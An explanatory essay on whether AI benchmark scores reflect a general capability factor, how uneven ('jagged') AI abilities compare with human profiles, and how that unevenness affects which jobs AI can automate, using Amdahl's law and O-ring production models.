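Each of these mechanisms has a possible counterpart in AI. A longer training run might improve one general ability to find patterns. Benchmarks might correlate because nearly all of them require a model to read instructions and keep track of several steps. The ADeLe ratings support this second possibility, since they show that a single question can require many abilities at once. Learning one skill might also make another easier to learn, as programming might do for logic. Researchers could check this by testing saved versions of a model from different stages of its training.

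For machines, the common cause could be the developer, a possibility with no close human equivalent. Greg Burnham's Epoch AI essay describes a "contingent" world in which a company with more money, data and skilled staff can improve many separate abilities at once. Its models will beat a weaker company's at everything, just as pupils at a good school may do better in both French and chemistry. In the essay's "deep" world, the common cause is an ability of the model itself.

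Krakauer makes a similar distinction between a shared mechanism, such as the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), and shared training text. But a feature that every model shares can't by itself explain why some models score higher than others. Design and training text can produce a correlation only where they differ between models, for example in how much text a model was trained on or how well its developer filtered it. A common design may still explain why more training improves many abilities together.

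#### What the component called "Claudiness" shows

Burnham looked for signs of the contingent world in the variance left after removing the general factor. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023, and its first component explained about half of the variance. That component's weights were all positive, and the largest were fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30.

The first component explains half of the variance in this set of benchmarks, which is about as much as *g* explains in people and much less than the 75–90% in several other studies of AI. A first component's share can't be lower than the average correlation, so these benchmarks must correlate at about 0.5 or less on average. The set included tests of video, spatial reasoning and computer use alongside mathematics and code. This suggests that the apparent difference between people and machines comes partly from the narrower range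 of tests in other AI studies.

The second component was only about as large as chance might produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Use of a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Use of a computer desktop | 0.35 |
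| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first described the component as strength at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as Claude's. Anthropic's models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, had the five highest scores on the component, and OpenAI's models had the five lowest. Burnham therefore named it "Claudiness".

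GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are both among the five lowest on the component, so it does not simply track overall ability. The component also fits Anthropic's focus on programming agents. If work on agents had improved everything equally, Claude should have been just as strong at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world, but not very strong evidence.

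There are reasons to give it even less weight. The five Claude models are not independent cases, because they come from one company and probably share much of their data and training methods. Filling gaps in the table with estimates from similar models may also have exaggerated how alike the Claude models are, since the models most similar to one Claude model may often be other Claude models. Burnham also named the component after seeing the results, so it would be worth checking whether the same component appears among newer models.

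Even a robust second component would refute only the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers can raise just one ability. It would still be compatible with a strong general ability plus some specialisation. Finding no component beyond the first would not refute the contingent world either, because if every developer works to improve the same skills at the same time, those skills will rise together and not form separate components.

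#### Apparent trade-offs below the general factor

Krakauer's analysis seems to offer stronger evidence that abilities compete. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming.

However, the method would produce much the same negative average whether or not the abilities competed. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero. When five variables of equal variance always add up to zero, the average correlation between them is exactly −0.25.

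The correlations among the remainders could still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). But the first correlation fell from 0.92 among seven models released up to March 2024 to 0.13 among seven released in the following six months. Parallel analysis also found no second component larger than chance would produce.

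### Does training in one area improve others?

The clearest way to tell the two worlds apart would be to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves. Developers already train models this way on a large scale with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answers. In the deep world, training on them should also improve distant skills, such as judging what a character in a story believes, while in the contingent world those skills would need their own training.

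Comparisons between finished models suggest that training in reasoning carries over to some other tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the models trained to reason at length were also better at understanding other minds. In Krakauer's data, two such models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, tied for the highest score on the general component, and the benchmark with the largest weight on that component was a test of general knowledge. But developers change many things between one model and the next, including the training text, so the gains may have other causes.

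Training on one kind of task does not always help with others. Anthropic's work on agents did not make the Claude models of 2024 and 2025 exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the models that Burnell and colleagues studied, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction, so training can also harm an ability. This mixed evidence most plausibly means that training on one kind of task helps with some others, but much less evenly than a single ability would imply.

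Burnham notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, and considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. If practice in programming were enough to make a model a good accountant, developers would have less reason to pay for accounting exercises. But they might buy the exercises even if skills transferred well, because direct practice could still be the quickest way to improve a product. They might also hope that a wide range of exercises will improve the model at other tasks.

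A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers would take three copies of one model, train one further on mathematics, another on programming and the third on ordinary text, and then test all three on unrelated tasks. Because the copies would start out identical, differences between them would show the effect of the extra training. The result could still depend on the size of the model and the variety of the training exercises.

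Burnham suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual and testing whether its scores follow the general factor, which does not require training a model. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because people pay more attention to those on which the best models do badly. The NeuroCognition tests are close to what Burnham proposes, and most of their results did follow general capability. But they adapt well-known psychological tests, which may have been in the models' training data.

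If the contingent world is closer to the truth, models can still keep improving at nearly everything. Developers only need enough data and computing power for each skill, and Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle to how many skills they can add. But broad progress would depend on continued investment in each skill. In the deep world, some skills would improve even if no developer deliberately trained them.

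### Where the comparison with people fails

AI models are not independent draws from a population. Krakauer's 39 models came from seven organisations, with 29 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They provide much less information than 39 unrelated models would, just as testing 39 people from seven families would give a psychologist much less information than testing 39 unrelated people.

Near-copies make the problem worse on public leaderboards, where anyone can upload a slightly altered model. Ilić and Gignac removed many of them by treating two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by only a few letters. This is a sensible shortcut, but it would keep copies with very different names and could discard different models with similar names.

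Developers also tune models to the tests. Krakauer describes a feedback loop in which developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks, while benchmark designers choose new questions with current models' abilities in mind. Schools also sometimes teach to the test, but psychologists try to keep intelligence test questions secret. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether the general factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement.

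Tests can measure models more precisely than people, because a person tires after a few dozen questions whereas a model can answer thousands. The language-model tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac report that the parts of a leading human intelligence test have a reliability of 0.88 according to its manual, but probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the average human correlation from 0.45–0.50 to roughly 0.56–0.67, but the average for language models only from 0.73 to 0.75. Measurement error may therefore explain as much as half of the difference between people and models, or more. Consistent with this, correlations between the shortest language-model tests, those with 52 questions or fewer, averaged 0.63.

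The human hierarchy of abilities may not fit machines either. Freiesleben recommends starting with it because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but accepts that reasoning could have a different place among a language model's abilities. Early evidence suggests a poor fit, since Ilić and Gignac's tests did not divide into the four human abilities they were meant to represent.

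The most important limit, for people as well as machines, is that a general factor describes how individuals differ but explains little about how any one of them works. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the theory of general intelligence goes further by treating the factor as something inside each person that produces their performance. The mutualism simulation shows that two individuals can have the same general score for quite different reasons.

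Researchers can at least look inside machines. Freiesleben notes that they have found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but have made only fragmentary progress on complex abilities such as reasoning. A mechanism that affected performance on many unrelated tasks and was stronger in more capable models would be much better evidence for the deep world than more correlations.

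## Why models that rank alike can be uneven compared with people

The general factor comes only from comparing models with one another, so every model in a sample could score far above people on one test and far below them on another.

### What standardising removes

A simple way to see this is to write a model's score as the sum of three parts:

score = benchmark level + loading × general capability + remainder

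The benchmark level is the average score of the models in the sample. The loading is the number of points that each extra unit of general capability adds, and the remainder is specific to that model on that benchmark. Subtracting the human score gives the model's lead over people:

lead = (benchmark level − human score) + loading × general capability + remainder

Standardising subtracts each benchmark's average score, so the correlations are the same whether the average model scores 50 points above people or 50 points below. It also divides by the spread of the scores, so the correlations don't show how many points a unit of capability adds.

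Take an invented example in which three models sit an exam and play a game, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Exam | Game | Lead over people on the exam | Lead over people in the game | Difference between the leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 | −40 | −85 | 45 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | −10 | −80 | 70 |
| Model C | 80 | 15 | +20 | −75 | 95 |
| People | 60 | 90 | | | |

The models' exam and game scores have a correlation of 1, so one factor explains all the differences between the models' scores. If their general capability is −1, 0 and 1, the exam has a level of 50 and a loading of 30, the game has a level of 10 and a loading of 5, and the remainders are all zero. Yet the best model scores 20 points higher than people on the exam and 75 points lower in the game.

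Model C is also the most uneven of the three, because each unit of capability adds 30 points to the exam score but only 5 to the game score. If the pattern continued, models would match people on the exam at a capability of one-third and in the game at 16. So even in the "deep" world, where one ability determines everything, AI could reach human level at two kinds of work many years apart.

Factor analysis can detect this unevenness if the table includes people. Adding them as a fourth row lowers the correlation between exam and game scores from 1 to 0.30.

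Real models also seem to share a profile that a factor analysis would discard. Prunty and colleagues used 19,535 benchmark questions to estimate the profiles of six Google and OpenAI models. They merged abilities that questions usually demand together, which left eight dimensions. All six profiles have a similar shape. On a logarithmic scale, the models average 5.6 for knowledge of facts, 4.0 for language, 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of objects that are out of sight). The models' overall averages differ much less, ranging from about 2.6 to 3.7.

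The study does not show how much that shape differs from a human one, because its 410 human participants, all employees, rated which abilities their work requires but did not take the tests. The levels are also not equivalent across dimensions, so a low figure for object permanence does not prove that models are further below people in object permanence than in planning.

### Scoring models against human abilities

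*A Definition of AGI* has a human reference built in. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score. Assessors judge a model on a large collection of small tasks, many of them easy for people. *A Definition of AGI* gives these scores for two OpenAI models:

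| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned. Full marks correspond to a well-educated adult, so the scale shows where a model falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds it. The scale weights abilities equally to reward breadth, and the total is not meant to predict how many jobs a model could do.

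Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) objected that such efforts lack robust comparisons with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

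The framework's protocol would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary school the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, including access to tools. A system's level on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. The framework is so far only a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

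In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) compared six models from 2023 and 2024 with human norms. They gave the models adapted parts of the Wechsler scale, a standard adult intelligence test, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models were mostly at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six were below the 1st percentile.

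The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 145 for verbal comprehension (99.9th percentile) and 81 for perceptual reasoning (10th percentile). Both scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among people. If the two correlate at 0.5, the difference between a person's scores also has a standard deviation of 15. If those differences follow a bell curve, only about one person in 50,000 would have a gap of 64 points or more. Claude had the highest perceptual reasoning score of the six models, so the others' scores were probably even more unusual by human standards. However, some of the verbal scores may be too high because models may have seen similar questions in training.

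Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to reduce a profile to one number. For each test, they take the model's lead over the human average and divide it by the standard deviation of people's scores:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The z-values are limited to a range such as −3 to +3, so one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-values across tests. It is 0 if z is the same on every test, whether the model is above or below people, so it measures unevenness separately from overall ability.

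Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score is +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41% and people averaged 64.2%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. Together these give an index of 1.50. The example is meant only as an illustration, and two tests are too few to characterise a model. The comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics figures come from strong competitors. Ordinary adults would do much worse at the competition, so comparing the model with them on both tests would probably make it look more jagged.

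### People and models in the same table

An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from late August 2026, added nine human groups to the models, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. A single scale could not fit both people and models across all the benchmarks, because most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles and do little better than guess on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. The researchers could fit a single scale only after leaving out eight benchmarks that are easy for people.

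They then fitted a version with four dimensions, which they named after the benchmarks most closely tied to each:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human group. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, experts scored 81% and the best model 95%. A well-educated generalist scored 22%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would earn.
- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks such as software projects, the best models were at about the level of a skilled generalist.
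- On fluid intelligence, which here means mostly abstract visual puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts.
- On older question-answering tests, people appeared to lead, but no leading model of 2026 had taken those tests.

These placements are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the fit did not produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists on every dimension. That assumption rules out one way people might be uneven. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, though the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence in those runs.

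Still, this shows the same pattern as the invented example, on a larger scale. The original index fits the models well with one number each, and one number becomes inadequate mainly when people are added.

### Famous proofs and simple games

In the autumn of 2026, AI reached a level in mathematics that few people ever reach. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids under an outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes him as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude", so it is partly a human achievement.

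A few months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple puzzle games launched in March 2026. The games give the player no rules and no stated goal. People can solve all of them, though any one person may not solve every game.

The weakness depended heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condensed long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

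Later models show the same pattern. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has a standard harness in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

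| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

With the adapter, the best models no longer do worse than people on this test. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure is less reliable than the overall scores, because ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

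The standard harness column is better for ranking models, because that harness treats all companies' models alike. It is less fair for comparing models with people, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that loses most of its reasoning is at a disadvantage. The Google DeepMind framework recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledges that the result then depends partly on the harness. Forecasts of what AI can do at work should also be based on the whole system. The large gap between the columns suggests that these models could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game but had trouble building on what they had worked out.

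Clear examples of short, screen-based tasks that untrained people do better than AI models are getting harder to find. Older evidence suggests that people do better at tasks that need lasting memory or attention to visual details, such as a missing part of a picture, but it comes from models no newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Designers of tests like ARC-AGI look for tasks that people do easily and models do poorly, and they replace a test once models have mastered it. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. This selection probably makes such tasks seem more common in current tests than they are in general.

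The proofs exaggerate the contrast in the other direction. A famous proof is the best result from an unknown number of attempts, whereas a benchmark score is an average over all the questions. Success on the Riemann hypothesis does not show how often a model would solve an open problem chosen at random. Faisal also reports that the ARC Prize team attributes the achievements in proofs and games to the same abilities: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. On that view, the two achievements are more closely related than they look, which helps explain why both arrived in the same few months.

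### Is jaggedness an artefact of the human yardstick?

Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people. Morris and colleagues call it "inherently anthropocentric" and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. If models were the standard instead, people would be the jagged ones. In the invented example, people score 20 points below the best model on the exam and 75 points above it in the game. Those gaps are the same size whichever side is the standard, so jaggedness is a property of the comparison and not of the models alone.

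The mismatch between AI and human abilities still matters. Employers designed most jobs for people, and Prunty and colleagues point out that employers normally assume every applicant has basic abilities, such as perceiving a cluttered room correctly. That assumption fails when a system's abilities don't match people's, whichever side one calls jagged.

The choice of people matters more. The experts in these comparisons are chemists for a chemistry test and programmers for a programming test, so comparing one model with all of them sets a standard that no individual could meet. Individuals are uneven too, and no one is surprised by a chemist who can't program. But the Wechsler norms describe how much individuals vary, and by those norms the gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores was far outside the usual range.

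Some unevenness is visible even without human scores. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales as text and 39 as pictures, with the same mathematical structure. Across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, performance rose quickly towards mastery on the text version but much more slowly on the pictures. Algebra ability can't explain the difference, because both versions require the same algebra. The researchers suspect a limit in the models' design, but they accept that a shortage of visual training data could also be responsible. Their results don't show which explanation is right, and a shortage of data would be much easier to fix.

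Evidence from creative tasks is harder to interpret. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The average number of ideas correlated at 0.76 with results on a general creativity test, but some models ranked differently on the two tests. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions and OpenAI's on the general test. That correlation is close to the median for AI benchmarks, so such differences are compatible with a strong general factor.

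Mathur and colleagues also found that the stronger models' idea counts varied more from question to question. But a model that produced three times as many ideas on every question would also have three times the range, without being proportionally more uneven. Some questions may also allow fewer good answers than others. Without people or some other reference for comparison, it is difficult to tell whether a model is uneven or the questions differ in difficulty.

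### Are profiles becoming more even?

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The score on the visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75%, while the mathematics score had little room to improve and rose from 13.2 to 14.25 out of 15. Perfect scores on both tests would give z-values of +2.50 and +1.57, and an index of 0.47. The index will therefore approach 0.47 as models near full marks, however much they improve at harder mathematics.

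The exam-and-game example has the same problem. The difference between the models' lead over people on the exam and their lead in the game grows with capability until the exam score reaches its maximum of 100, when the difference is about 112 points. After that, only the game score can rise, so the difference shrinks to 40 points by the time models match people in the game, although the relationship between the two abilities has not changed. Measured jaggedness may therefore fall only because the exam can't measure further improvement.

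GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten human abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero on only one. However, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because GPT-5 gained 6 or 7 points on some abilities and nothing on three others. Later models will necessarily look more even as their total scores approach 100%, because each ability is worth at most 10 points.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues avoided some of these limits by writing harder tests. Their memory tests, for example, use sequences of up to 1,600 items, while the human versions stop at eight or nine. Across nine tests, the odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model got a question right half of the time, the newer one would get it right about 98% of the time. Progress was slower at spotting the missing part of a picture, and OpenAI's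 models were similarly uneven in visual reasoning.

In the workplace profiles, by contrast, the strongest model did best where the others were weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, compared with 2.37 for the next model, while the six models differed relatively little in knowledge and language. Object permanence was still among Gemini's weakest dimensions. Prominent weaknesses can also disappear quickly. In the competition on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The winning entries were built for the competition, so they show that the gap could be closed, but not that general-purpose models closed it as quickly.

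There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI is losing its weaknesses relative to ordinary people. But its strengths have grown too, so its profile may not be becoming more even. A model that could win a mathematics competition in 2025 was already far above most adults, and the proofs of 2026 solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Percentiles, capped z-scores and scores that stop at human level all leave out most of that gain.

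Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that an advanced enough system might learn to repair its own weaknesses. Developers can also combine models with different strengths. Mathur and colleagues found that groups of models produced more scientific ideas than any member did alone. Combining models would not help with a weakness they all share, however.

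## How uneven abilities decide which jobs can be automated

A weakness that every AI model shares keeps people employed only in jobs that need the missing ability. To see which jobs those are, suppose that each job requires a certain level of several abilities, and that AI can do the whole job once it reaches the required level in every one of them. Three quantities then matter:

- g is the AI's general capability.
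- oᵢ is its offset in ability i, meaning how far its level in that ability lies above or below g.
- rᵢ is the level of ability i that the job requires.

The AI's level in ability i is g + oᵢ, so it meets the requirement once g reaches rᵢ − oᵢ. The general capability needed for the whole job, g*, is the largest of these values across all the abilities that the job needs:

g* = max (rᵢ − oᵢ)

The following numbers are invented.

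| | Code | Mathematics | Computer use | Judgment | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's offset | +3 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Research requires | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | none |
| Clerical work requires | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Nursing requires | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For research, the four values are 5 − 3 = 2 for code, 5 − 2 = 3 for mathematics, 3 for computer use and 4 + 2 = 6 for judgment. AI therefore needs a general capability of 6, the largest of the four, to take over research. If its profile were even, with every offset at zero, it would need only 5.

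| Job | Capability needed with an even profile | Capability needed with the uneven profile | What holds the uneven AI back longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 6 | Judgment |
| Clerical work | 3 | 3 | Computer use and judgment |
| Nursing | 3 | 8 | Physical work |

With an even profile, AI would take over clerical work and nursing at the same time, and research later. The uneven profile delays research, but it delays nursing much more, so research comes before nursing. The offsets average slightly below zero, which accounts for a little of the delay. Raising them all by 0.4 to correct for this gives 5.6, 2.6 and 7.6, which leaves the order unchanged.

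Unevenness can also let AI automate a job sooner. If research required a judgment level of only 2, the uneven AI could do it at a capability of 4, sooner than an even one. If it required a level of 3, unevenness would make no difference. A forecast of when AI will take over research therefore depends heavily on how much judgment research needs and how far AI's judgment lags behind its other abilities, and both are hard to measure.

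A strong general factor doesn't determine the order in which jobs can be automated. As with the exam and the game in the earlier example, a single factor would explain all the differences between AI systems here, whatever the offsets. If physical skill rose by only half a point for each point of general capability, an AI system would need a general capability of 16 instead of 8 to automate nursing.

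Shortly before AI can do a job alone, it may already be far better than people at most of it. At a capability of 3, the uneven AI meets every requirement of research except judgment. By the time it meets that one too, its level in code is 9, although research needs only 5. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that the worst performance of a very uneven AI is a lagging indicator. By the time it matches people's, the AI's average will be far above theirs.

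### Partial automation and Amdahl's law

The threshold rule identifies the point at which a job no longer needs a person, but AI can raise output long before that. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors, gives a first estimate. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job speeds up by

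1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 90 of them tenfold. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, so with the other 10 the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

The 10 slow hours started as a tenth of the project and are now more than half of it. They have become the bottleneck task, which limits the output of the whole job because it is done worst or slowest. If AI did its share a hundred times faster instead of ten, the speed-up for the whole project would rise from 5.3 to 9.2 times. After that, only help with the 10 slow hours would make much difference.

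In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law to work that people share with AI agents. He or she assumes that a fixed fraction of the decisions in a task are unfamiliar to the AI and need a person, and that the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the task. Under these assumptions, human effort remains a bottleneck in large projects as well as small ones. The law also applies to teams made up only of AI agents. In the experiments of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), adding agents hardly helped with tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on tasks that were easy to divide, the speed-up was about 2.2, well below the law's prediction, so the law gives an upper limit that real teams may not reach.

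A firm could use a speed-up of 5.3 to produce the same output with 19% of the labour, or 5.3 times as much with the same staff, so the speed-up alone doesn't determine how many people keep their jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends on demand. Cheaper legal work might attract enough new clients to keep lawyers busy, or firms might need fewer lawyers.

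A few small tasks that AI can't do may prevent a job from being fully automated, even if AI greatly speeds up the rest. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough syntheses of medical research, in two days instead of the roughly twelve work-years the traditional method would have taken. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. If that took even 1% of the original time, it would be about six weeks of work, far longer than the AI's two days.

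#### A dispute about very large speed-ups

Amdahl's law matters most for forecasts of extreme acceleration. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, estimated that AI research would go 25 times faster once AI could do the job of the best human researcher, and 250 times faster once AI was vastly better than that. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objects that such figures require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a 250-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.5% of the work stays at its old pace.

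The forecasters had already offered a counterexample in which carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two, but AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. The law limits how much faster researchers can finish a fixed list of work, and it doesn't account for gains from choosing better work. The essay replies that AI research involves many different activities, and that good choices won't make up for every slow one.

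Part of the disagreement was about definitions. A comment in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggests reading each milestone in the forecast as a statement about AI's weakest relevant ability. AI then counts as a superhuman researcher only when it beats people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, which is equivalent to the threshold rule. On this reading, a persistent weakness delays the milestone but doesn't limit the speed-up afterwards. The essay's author accepted that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones.

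### O-ring production

Amdahl's law is about time. A different model is needed where a mistake in one task can ruin the rest. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named such a model after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving aside capital and scale, output is a product of task qualities:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone performs that task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Ten tasks at 0.95 give an output of about 0.60. If nine tasks are perfect and one has a quality of 0.3, output is 0.3 and can rise only if that one task improves.

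Coey uses this model to compare people, AI and teams of both. The figures below are invented.

| | Person | AI | Whichever is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Task 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Task 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The AI is better than the person at three of the four tasks, but working alone it produces about half as much. If handing the fourth task to a person adds almost no overhead, the team produces much more than either alone. An AI with a quality of 0.75 at every task would replace the person better, producing an output of 0.32, but it would add nothing to a team because the person is better at every task. Unevenness can therefore make an AI worse at replacing people but more useful for working with them.

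The result depends on what Coey calls scaffolding, the investment needed to give AI only the tasks it is good at. Some messy jobs are hard to split up this way. If tasks 1 and 4 had to go to the same worker, and tasks 2 and 3 also had to stay together, the best arrangement would give tasks 1 and 4 to the person and tasks 2 and 3 to the AI, and output would fall from 0.84 to 0.68.

The person also has to know which tasks the AI does badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long one, so they experience an average of 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens both spans, but the long one still takes up 80% of the crossing. A user who can see the supports can use only the safe parts, while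 one who can't may sensibly refuse to cross at all, even though much of the bridge would be useful.

#### When handing work back is expensive

Letting AI do a step that a person does better can save time overall, because people have to check whatever AI passes to them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of necessary steps. AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result, and it tries again until that result is right. In one example, the middle step of three takes a person 6 units of time, and AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time. A person should do that step if it is considered alone. But choosing the faster option for each step separately takes 35.4 units in total, while letting AI do all three takes 15.6, because the first step is slow for people and AI almost always gets it right.

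The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The cheapest arrangement uses no AI if the good and bad steps alternate, but uses AI for both good steps if they are next to each other. Counting the steps that AI can do would miss this difference. In data on real jobs and business processes, they found that AI tends to take over neighbouring steps and does a smaller share of the work where suitable steps are scattered. These patterns are consistent with the model, but they don't prove that the cost of checking is the reason.

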